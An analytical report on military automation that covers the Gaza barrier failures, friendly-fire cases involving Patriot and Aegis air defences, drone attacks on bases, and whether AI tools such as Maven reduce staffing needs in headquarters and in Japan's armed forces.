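The Israeli military's inquiries found that about 5,500 attackers entered Israel, according to JNS, a news agency. They made 114 breaches in the fence and attacked under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. Some avoided the fence by coming by sea or paraglider.

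Some of the failures were technical. JNS reports that a later review by a panel of military experts found the air force had not developed a response to low-flying threats such as drones. The Jerusalem Post reports that Gaza Division commanders had tried and failed to replace outdated machine guns with more effective cannons. Better guns and protected communications would have made the barrier harder to disable but would not have fixed the other problems.

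Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports the military's finding that the Gaza border barrier gave a false sense of security, and that confidence in it led the army to station fewer troops along the border. *Major internal investigation reveals IDF failures in October 7 attack* (Bunkall, 2025) describes the remaining force as the minimum for everyday threats. The army therefore depended more on sensors and remotely operated guns, and had fewer people to take over when they failed.

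Help was also slow to come. The attack began at 6:29 a.m., and about 120 attackers took over the base at the Erez crossing. A rescue force arrived at around 3 p.m., according to Ynet's *No defense plan, and 120 terrorists took over the base*. The base also lacked a plan for defending itself. More soldiers would probably have slowed the attackers, but without a plan or a warning, many of them might have been caught by surprise too.

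The lack of warning was a failure of intelligence. Military intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan, known as "Jericho Wall", in 2022. According to i24NEWS, the expert panel concluded that the army had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" but failed to interpret it. The panel also thought that proper analysis of further information received the night before the attack could have led to a clear warning. More cameras on the fence would not have changed how analysts read the plan.

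This reflected Israeli commanders' assumptions that Hamas was a secondary threat and that they could contain any attack along the fence. A week before the attack, Hamas tested its methods by blowing up a beam that helped hold up the fence, and according to The Jerusalem Post, the army did not respond. The newspaper also reports that Yossi Langotsky had suggested an exercise in which someone would play Hamas and look for ways through the barrier, but he doesn't think anyone held it. The exercise would have cost very little compared with the barrier.

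The evidence is better for some of these failures than for others. The panel graded 25 of the military's inquiries. Ynet reports that the panel judged the inquiry into the border's defensive concept thorough and reliable, the work on assumptions about Hamas only partial, and the inquiry into the night before the attack poor. It would therefore be unwise to estimate each failure's contribution as a percentage.

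Gaza also shows why the false-alarm example covers only part of a guard's job. Software that filters out deer helps guards find one person in the dark. Thousands of attackers and 114 breaches are obvious without a classifier, but responding to them requires enough soldiers nearby. A force of 6,000 with good software might therefore catch most defectors and trespassers on the Korean border and still be far too small to stop an attack.

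South Korea plans to keep combat units behind the fence and give them more time to train, which should make its border less fragile than Gaza's was. The difference depends on how quickly those units can reach the fence after the cameras fail. The Army could measure this during the 2027 trial by switching off a division's cameras and data links without notice and timing how long the first battalion takes to arrive.

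## Who is in control when an attack leaves only seconds?

Border guards can usually turn a camera or ring a colleague before they send anyone, but a crew defending a base against missiles or attack drones may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire. Armed forces therefore sometimes let the software fire by itself while people supervise, which is known as having a human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

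### How many seconds an operator has

In a hypothetical example, a base's radar detects a drone 3 kilometres away, approaching at 150 kilometres an hour. It will arrive in 72 seconds, which gives an operator time to look at the track, check whether a friendly aircraft is due and approve a shot. If five drones arrive together and she handles them one at a time, she has about 14 seconds for each.

In practice she has less time, because the gun must destroy the drones before they reach the base. Suppose it needs five seconds for each drone and has to hit them at least 500 metres away, which takes 12 seconds off the total. Against one drone, she can wait 55 seconds before firing. Against five, the gun must start firing within 35 seconds, and against 12 it must start as soon as the radar detects them.

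She could approve all five shots at once, which would give her 35 seconds to decide. But she would then be judging the group rather than each target, and one of the five might be a friendly helicopter on its way home.

Better sensors can give her more time. A radar that detects the drones at 9 kilometres gives her 216 seconds, or about 43 for each of the five. But low-flying drones can stay hidden behind hills or buildings until they are close, and a jet-powered drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres in 22 seconds.

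Ballistic missiles are harder still. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, considers these engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode.

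According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to trust it too much.

### What people decide before the attack

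People still make decisions about an automatic defence, but they make most of them hours or months before an attack. The table shows what they might decide for the invented base.

| Decision | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protected area | Fire only at objects within 3 km that are heading for the base | The area includes a route that friendly aircraft use |
| Target classes | Small objects flying below 500 m at 80–250 km/h | Friendly drones fit the description |
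| Weapon status | Fire at anything not identified as friendly, or only at what is identified as hostile | Under the first rule, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is a target |
| When automatic mode is allowed | Only after a warning, and only against three or more objects | The attack comes without a warning |
| When to switch it off | When a friendly helicopter is within 10 km, or the link to headquarters fails | An enemy who jams the link also turns off the automatic defence |

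The commander may make some of these decisions, and a programmer who has never seen the base may make others. American policy allows this. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the human-in-the-loop requirement officials often cite does not exist.

### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

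The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar display showed an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They checked it with identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

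The symbol was wrong because Patriot's computer classified targets as hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF probably had a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board believed the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

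The battery was working largely by itself. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit lacked its normal links to others, not that the machine acted alone. A fuller picture of the airspace would probably have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

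The crew's training also made a mistake more likely. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A minute might have been long enough in this case, but a crew who believed that a missile was about to hit them had a strong reason to fire before the minute was up.

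US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors. The British explanation is more useful, because some transponders will always fail in a war and the defence has to allow for that.

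### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, Hawley writes, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire a missile until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to give commanders a second look before the system fired.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found White's aircraft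 instead.

The official account is much shorter. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports CENTCOM's finding that two batteries mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. CENTCOM's public summary did not explain the mistake. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported the investigation's conclusion in December 2004, 20 months after White's death.

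If Hawley is right, the computer never classified White's aircraft as a missile, and software better at recognising aircraft might not have saved him. Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned colleagues about the automatic mode in 1992 and felt events had proved him right. But he discussed the case with the Army's investigators and later worked on its study of the human errors, so his account deserves considerable weight.

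An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board judged the officer with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### A low error rate and 41,000 flights

Patriot also did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas Patriot defended. It counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

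Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same period, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 missions, a rate that would look excellent in a test. The two rates differ so much because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, the same kind of imbalance that explains false alarms at a fence.

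The board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, fixing the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. IFF had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

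The first change after White's death was that the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Iraq happened not to fire any more of them. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

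The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire, and it now trains crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaches them to question the computer's classification. Hawley considers this only a partial fix. After 1991 the Army had reduced the training and experience level of its crews. By 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when something unexpected happened.

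Experience matters because supervising is difficult. Major General Michael Vane described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator has to notice that something is wrong after a long period in which nothing was, and understand the system well enough to overrule it. Hawley concludes that an automated system is in practice fully automatic when its crew is inadequately trained.

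### Aegis and a captain's decision to fire

Aegis does a similar job on US Navy ships and, like Patriot, has an automatic mode. But in the best-documented recent accident, the ship's captain decided to fire.

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

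The Gettysburg's crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly" and thought all friendly aircraft had landed, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). They then mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had attacked the carrier's escorts that night. The ship's IFF and Link 16, a network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been failing for weeks, but the people on watch believed both were working.

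The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training and cohesion, and to a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake strongly enough.

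The ability to stop an engagement did not help either. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer leading the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute.

Investigators decided that the captain was wrong to fire, given all the information available to him, and the Navy removed him from command. The Navy also found that the IFF software fault affected other ships. The War Zone reports that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

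As with Patriot, IFF failed and the unit lacked an accurate picture of friendly flights. Breaking Defense reports that the Gettysburg's investigators also found too much reliance on the ship's technology. The captain's approval did not prevent the accident, so requiring approval would not necessarily have saved the two aircraft in 2003. One accident does not show that the Navy manages automation worse than the Army. More than 30 of its ships had taken part in sustained combat in the region, and nobody has published how often their crews correctly held fire.

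### Drones and the defence of bases

Cheap attack drones have brought the same problem to many more places, including supply bases that few enemies could previously reach. Ukraine has responded with Octopus, a drone that can find and destroy incoming Russian drones without human approval. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for each interception could lead to more deaths in a mass attack than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. The example of the 12 drones supports this, but the article gives no figures on how often Octopus hits the wrong target. Such mistakes may also do less harm than Patriot's if interceptors stay away from crewed aircraft, since the loss would be a friendly drone rather than a pilot.

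For American troops in Kuwait, the main failure came before anyone could decide to fire. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, a jet-powered Iranian drone killed six soldiers at a logistics headquarters in Port Shuaiba. Army investigators found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m., but a loudspeaker announced an "all clear" about 20 minutes before the strike. KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* reports that soldiers heard an unfamiliar sound for about ten seconds before it hit.

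No sensor had detected the drone, so neither an operator nor an automatic mode could have shot it down. Earlier decisions mattered more. The Army had moved the headquarters to the port partly because it thought Iran was unlikely to attack there. The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* reports that, according to officers, commanders knew the site lacked defences against drones. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports that the unit had asked for more protection the week before but never received it.

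The Army's conclusion that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties is therefore hard to accept without an answer to these complaints. The investigators were looking for facts rather than misconduct, and the Army blacked out much of their report. More interceptors might not have helped without better sensors, but the ten seconds of sound suggest that even a simple acoustic detector could have given a short warning.

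The attack resembled one in January 2024, when a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan. According to an initial assessment described in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, the drone may have flown too low for the base to detect. The base had electronic equipment for disrupting drones but no weapon that could shoot one down. Officials had considered the threat there relatively low.

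About 21 hours after the Port Shuaiba strike, the opposite mistake happened over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American fighters. All six crew members survived. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles while responding to airborne activity, possibly Iranian drones. If so, a pilot probably made the mistake, which would make this case different from Patriot's. Neither government had confirmed the weapon when Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* appeared, so the incident is not evidence against automatic defence.

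### Can people exercise control in advance?

A large attack moves too fast for people to approve each shot. Hawley, who is critical of how the Army used Patriot, accepts that operators could be overwhelmed if they intervened too closely against many ballistic missiles. People can still exercise control by deciding where, when and against what the system may fire.

The Patriot cases show that such control can fail when it restricts automatic fire to certain target classes, because the restriction depends on the same classification that may be wrong. In April 2003 the batteries were in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, but this did not protect White because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. Limits on area and time are less vulnerable to this error. If a base forbids automatic fire into a corridor used by returning aircraft, a pilot there is safer even when the computer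 mistakes her aircraft for a missile. The interceptor must also stay within the limit, since the one that killed White found a target that nobody had chosen.

Limiting the time spent in automatic mode can greatly reduce the risk to friendly aircraft. Suppose 100 friendly aircraft pass the invented base each day, and the software would fire at one in 5,000 of them. In permanent automatic mode, it would fire at a friendly aircraft about once every 50 days. If the base used automatic mode for an average of half an hour a day, and flights were spread evenly, this would happen about once every six and a half years. Keeping half the flights out of the protected area would halve the remaining risk.

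These figures are probably too optimistic, because the base would use automatic mode during attacks, when friendly aircraft are also taking off and returning, and flight plans are changing. The Gettysburg fired on a night when the Navy had unexpectedly sent extra jets to defend the carrier group. The limits also carry a risk, because a base that switched off automatic mode at every "all clear" would have had it off when the drone reached Port Shuaiba.

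Control in advance therefore requires people to keep the settings up to date. In 2003, the criteria for anti-radiation missiles did not fit the threat from Iraq, and the planners who wrote the Tornado's return procedures had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were. Both mistakes existed long before the crew's final minute, when there was still time to correct them. Commanders also need to understand the settings they approve, because otherwise they have no more control than an operator who approves a symbol.

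A fairly simple improvement would be to make automatic mode expire after, say, 30 minutes unless a commander renews it. She could use the last five minutes to check which friendly aircraft are due, whether IFF is working and whether the protected area still makes sense. If an attack were under way when the period ended, the system could extend it briefly instead of shutting down. She still could not judge each drone, but she would have time to decide whether automatic mode should continue.

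## Can AI make up for a shortage of people?

Software can take over most of a task but free far fewer people than its share of the task suggests, because it also creates work. Even when software does all the firing, people have to keep its settings up to date, repair the radar and train the crew. Planning, supply and guarding are similar. The best-known figure for staff savings is that 20 people with Maven Smart System did targeting work that once took 2,000, but this figure leaves out most of the extra work.

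### Twenty people against 2,000

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven, reports that the corps matched the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" of the 2003 Iraq war, which many people consider the most efficient in American military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, while the earlier cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff.

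The 20 are therefore the members of a cell, while the 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported one. *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force account that Orban wrote during the war, describes a 25-person team that was probably the cell behind the 2,000 figure. The team worked inside the Combined Air Operations Center, the headquarters on the Arabian Peninsula that ran the air campaign. Counting only cell members, the comparison is 20 people against 25.

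The 2,000 people in Probasco's comparison were probably the whole staff of the operations centre. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a compilation of statistics, gives the centre's strength as 1,966 on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. The 2,000 aren't identified in the comparison, so this is an inference from how close the two numbers are.

Those 1,966 people did much more than urgent targeting. They ran a campaign that included 41,404 flights in 30 days, thousands of them for cargo or refuelling, and managed about 1,200 airspace restrictions a day. Only 156 missions were against "time-sensitive" targets, which meant leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Another 686 were against other mobile or important targets. Together, these made up about 28 missions a day. Even if 20 people had taken over all of them, most of the centre's staff would still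 have had other work to do.

Saying that Maven saved five people would be just as misleading. The 25 relied on other planners in the centre, who had to agree before any attack went ahead, and Maven replaces some of that support by putting satellite images and approvals in one program. But the corps's 20 also had support. At least 21 companies helped develop the software, and some of Probasco's interviewees said as many as 70 did. When a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers worked with the developers to improve it. A fair comparison would include everyone supporting each cell, but Probasco gives no such total for the 20.

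The conditions also differed. The 2003 cell worked in a live war and, according to *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), had to estimate the danger to civilians before each strike and find ways to reduce it. The corps worked in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise. Probasco doesn't define "performance" in her comparison, so it could mean targets per day, minutes per target or the share of correct decisions.

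The claim lost its qualifications as people repeated it. CSET's page for *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024) summarizes Probasco's study and says that the corps needs "two thousand fewer servicemembers". In 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that the work had "required" 2,000 people in 2003, and dated the achievement to 2022. CSIS dates the achievement to exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it quotes Probasco's original passage, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

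Retired Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the corps, gave a much smaller figure. *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, Hvylya's summary of an article in The Economist, reports him as saying that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. A tenth of 2,000 is 200. He may have had different work in mind, and he added that the system has improved since.

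CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, as saying that before such tools, people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering and the analysis took as long as before, work that once took 2,000 people would still need about 60.

The clearest change is in output, and none of these figures shows that a headquarters became smaller. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Army leaders want to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An army that uses the time it saves to attack ten times as many targets has not solved a shortage of people, and may need more people to supply the weapons.

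### Hours saved and posts saved

A headquarters can estimate its real saving with a simple sum:

posts saved = production posts × share of work saved − checking − upkeep − manual reserve

A post is one full-time job. People in production posts produce documents and estimates, and the manual reserve is the people who can do that work by hand if the software fails. In this invented example, a headquarters has 40 staff, 24 of them in production posts, and AI saves 70% of the production work.

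| Item | Posts |
|---|---|
| Production work saved (70% of 24) | +16.8 |
| Checking the software's output | −4 |
| Upkeep of data and systems | −5 |
| Manual reserve | −4 |
| Net saving | 3.8 |

The net saving is 9.5% of the staff, so the headquarters would still need more than 36 of its 40 people, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise a 70% reduction in the time spent on documents. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

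| Change to the example | Net saving in posts |
|---|---|
| AI saves 80% of production work | 6.2 |
| AI saves 60% | 1.4 |
| AI saves 50% | −1.0 |
| Checking takes 8 posts instead of 4 | −0.2 |
| Upkeep takes 2.5 posts instead of 5 | 6.3 |
| No manual reserve | 7.8 |

The share of work saved and the number of production posts affect the result most, but a headquarters can count its production posts before it buys anything. Raising or lowering the share of work saved by a tenth, from 70% to 77% or 63%, changes the result by 1.7 posts. The same proportional change in checking, upkeep or the reserve changes it by at most 0.5. If the share of work saved is below about 54%, the headquarters needs more people than before.

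The amount of checking is harder to predict, and doubling it wipes out the saving. Software usually gives people more to check, as in the DASH trial, where two tools each produced about 300 solutions per problem. A headquarters can limit this by asking for three options instead of 300, but it then depends more on how the software picks them.

Somebody has to turn slides and spreadsheets into data the software can use, and keep doing so as units change their reports, which is why the upkeep figure may look high for a staff of 40. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend data and evaluation support teams at every combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport). They also expect the algorithms and the people to need continual retraining. Several headquarters could share a team, which would reduce the upkeep for each.

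The reserve takes up four posts and is the easiest item to cut in peacetime. If the software failed, the headquarters would have its 7.2 production posts, the four in reserve, and the four checkers, who would be available because they had nothing to check. These 15.2 posts could do about 63% of the work that 24 used to do. Without the reserve, they could do only 47%. A commander might accept that for a day or two and drop the less urgent reports. But the checkers could only take over if they regularly practised planning by hand, which also takes time.

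A calculated saving in staff time may not free anyone for other work. If the 24 production posts are divided equally among six sections, each section saves about 0.6 of a post, so none can give up a person unless the headquarters merges sections or shares staff between them. The new work also requires different skills. The headquarters might need four fewer lieutenants to write briefings but five more data specialists, whom private companies also want to hire.

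Even if the software does not reduce the number of people needed overall, it could be worth having. A staff of 40 that finishes its estimates in an hour instead of a day gains time, which is often what a headquarters lacks most. But the software would not make up for a shortage of recruits.

### Japan's missing recruits

Japan's main shortage is of recruits. In *The personnel base of the Japan Self-Defense Forces*, a study for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Sato reports that the country's armed forces had 220,252 people for 247,154 authorised posts in March 2025. That left 26,902 posts vacant.

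| Rank | Authorised | Actual | Vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 46,788 | 43,434 | 3,354 |
| Warrant officers | 4,883 | 4,699 | 184 |
| Upper enlisted | 141,848 | 139,572 | 2,276 |
| Lower enlisted | 53,635 | 32,547 | 21,088 |

About 78% of the vacancies in Japan's military are in the lowest ranks, where only 61% of posts are filled, compared with 93% for officers. Software that drafts plans mostly saves officers' time, so Japan has a stronger case for automating work that junior soldiers do, such as patrolling a fence.

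Japan's pool of possible recruits is shrinking. The country had 17.4 million people aged 18 to 26 in 1994 and 10.2 million in 2024, and is projected to have 7.2 million by 2044. In the 2023 financial year, its forces met only 30% of their target for fixed-term recruits, although this recovered to 66% the next year. Resignations rose from 5,742 in 2021 to 6,258 in 2023.

Most of the government's response doesn't involve AI. It raised starting pay for enlisted personnel by 13% and the maximum recruitment age from 26 to 32, and it is making more use of women and reservists. It also decided to replace the fixed-term route, starting in the 2026 financial year, with one that offers full military status and better pay from the start. These measures may fill more posts in the next few years than automation does, but they can't increase the number of 18-year-olds.

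The AI policy that Japan's defence ministry issued in July 2024 names seven priority areas, including command and control. It promotes AI for generating plans, supporting targeting and speeding up analysis. Sato thinks these uses could help the Air Self-Defense Force streamline its command structure, which has four regional headquarters under a central Air Defense Command. In March 2025 Japan added a Joint Operations Command above them. If these headquarters duplicate each other's staff work, removing the duplication would save posts even without AI.

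Sato expects automation to save labour in guarding bases. The air force guards about 70 bases and smaller installations day and night, and the defence ministry's 2025 budget included tests of remote surveillance for garrisons. Sato cites research suggesting that AI image analysis could cut the workload of people who watch directly by up to about 75%. The total saving would be smaller, because guards do more than watch. If 20 guards are on duty at a base and six of them watch fences or screens, a 75% cut in that work saves 4.5 posts, or 22.5% of the shift. If the new equipment needs two technicians to look after it, the saving drops to 2.5 posts. Sato also warns that drones and microwave weapons, which can disable several attacking drones at once, might increase the number of people a base needs.

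Sato also wants smaller ground crews whose members can each do several jobs, such as maintaining aircraft, refuelling them, driving and guarding. If four specialists are each busy 40% of the time, two people who can do all four jobs could in principle replace them on a quiet day. During an attack, aircraft may need fuel and repairs while the base also needs guards, and two people can't do all of that at the same time. The US Air Force has tried multi-skilling, with mixed results. Its Pacific command promotes it, while its European command has been more cautious because of the extra training and the risk that people become less expert in their main job.

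Japan plans to increase its fighter fleet from about 290 to 320, and Sato suggests that flying uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed fighters could make the extra fighters unnecessary. This would reduce the number of pilots needed, but the uncrewed aircraft would still need mechanics and might need more data analysts and communications staff.

Sato's most specific proposal is to lower the air force's authorised strength from 47,007 to around 45,000 over ten years. With the 42,608 people it had in March 2025, the share of posts filled would rise from 90.6% to 94.7%. The cut is reasonable if machines have removed 2,000 people's work. Otherwise, the same people will be doing the same work, and the official vacancy figure will no longer show how overstretched they are. Sato presents the change as matching posts to the people available, in parallel with automation, but gives no measured labour savings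 from Japanese bases to show how many posts could safely be cut.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine uses ground robots to carry supplies and hold some positions. These robots can ease a shortage of soldiers even if the work still takes as many people, because those people can work further from the enemy. Sato argues more generally that uncrewed systems are especially useful to a country with few people because they reduce its losses.

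Suppose two soldiers drive each load of supplies to a forward position, and each has a 3% chance of being killed or badly wounded on a trip. After 100 trips, the unit can expect to have lost six people. If robots make the trips instead, the unit might need an operator, a drone pilot to watch the route, a mechanic and someone to load the robots. That is twice as many people as before, but after 100 trips most or all of them should still be there. The unit will have lost robots, so it needs a steady supply of new ones.

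Holding a position is harder to automate. If each armed robot needs its own operator, controlling it around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes three operators a day. That is as many people as a sentry post needs, though the operators are safer. One operator could watch four robots and take control only when a sensor detects movement, which would cut the number of operators by three-quarters. But if the enemy attacked two positions at once, one robot would have to wait for the operator or fire without one.

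Other people have to recharge the robots, reload their guns and repair them. If this work keeps each robot away from its position one day in three, a unit needs three robots to keep two in place. The unit also needs soldiers nearby who can take over if the enemy jams the radio link or the robot's gun stops working. Counting only the soldiers at the position would leave all these people out, which is the same mistake as in the 20-against-2,000 comparison.

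### The case for a smaller headquarters

Some officers and analysts want to use AI to restructure headquarters as well as speed up their work. The essay in War on the Rocks on AI and military staffs proposes shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and leaving largely intact the part that coordinates it and is responsible for it. Collecting data and assembling briefings would be cut first, since they take many hours and need little judgement. Experienced officers would stay to question the software's output. Giving every section an AI assistant without reorganising the headquarters would, in the essay's view, miss the larger opportunity.

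A headquarters that merges its sections can combine scattered hours into whole posts, which solves the problem of the 0.6 of a post. Merging could also reduce the work of coordination. Ten sections that all deal with each other have 45 links to coordinate, and seven sections have 21. The commander, not AI, has to merge the sections, and some of the 24 links that disappear will have existed for good reasons.

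A smaller headquarters is also easier to move and harder for an enemy with drones and long-range missiles to find, because it needs fewer vehicles and sends out fewer radio signals. Moving posts away from the front adds to this benefit even when it doesn't reduce the army's total staff. In the invented headquarters, moving the five upkeep posts to a distant base would bring the reduction at the front to 8.8 people, or 22% of the staff, although the army as a whole would save only 3.8. The headquarters would then depend on a data link that the enemy will try to cut.

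In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) considers the same question for the Pentagon, where action officers handle the daily paperwork of policy. He divides their work into five stages: a task arrives, someone assigns it, an officer analyses the problem, the officer produces a paper or briefing, and someone follows it through. Canter has done this job and thinks agencies can automate much of it. But he warns that if they do so unevenly, teams that depend on each other will work at very different speeds. If writing takes two days of a ten-day process, the process will still take eight days even when software writes instantly, and the office that drafts faster will mostly wait for the others.

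Canter also worries that with too much automation, officers may lose the ability to think critically and nobody may be answerable for the work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the related risk that leaders will push to have fewer people make complex judgements because the software appears to make those judgements easier. In both cases, an army would lose the experienced people a smaller headquarters is supposed to keep.

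### What a small staff can't absorb

A large staff has spare people who can cover for those who are missing. Suppose a headquarters has six sections and each officer has a 10% chance of being unavailable on a given day because of injury, illness or a broken communications link. With three officers in each section, the chance that at least one section is empty is about 0.6%. With one officer in each, it is about 47%. These figures assume that absences are independent. They would not be if a missile hit the command post, but that is a reason to disperse the staff rather than reduce it.

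The War on the Rocks essay accepts this danger and adds two others. Officers may trust polished work that they did not produce and can't easily check. They may also lose the habit of planning by hand, so that the headquarters stops working when the network fails. An enemy can exploit officers' trust in this work without breaking into the software, by using decoy units or false signals. A small staff would then quickly process false information.

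The strongest objection is that a smaller headquarters would cut the junior posts in which officers learn to judge an estimate, partly by writing many of them. Suppose a headquarters needs ten experienced officers who each stay for five years, so it must replace two a year. If juniors serve for three years and one in four is good enough to become one of the ten, eight juniors must finish each year, which requires 24 junior posts. If the headquarters cuts these to 12 by taking in half as many juniors, only one new experienced officer a year will eventually qualify, and the ten will fall to five. The number of experienced officers would not start to fall for about three years, because the juniors already in post would still qualify at the old rate.

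Armies could instead train juniors on invented operations. A junior who plans 30 of these a year with software, and has an experienced officer criticise each one, may learn more than someone who spends three years formatting slides, since much production work teaches very little. But this training would take up the time of the same experienced officers who are supposed to check the software, and the army would have to keep paying juniors whose posts it had hoped to cut.

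### China's officer problem

China may be attempting something more ambitious. The War on the Rocks essay reports, second-hand, that Chinese procurement documents present AI partly as a remedy for perceived weaknesses among officers. Officials asking for money also have a reason to emphasise the problem a purchase is meant to solve. This evidence does not show that Chinese officers are generally weak or that the software has replaced their judgement.

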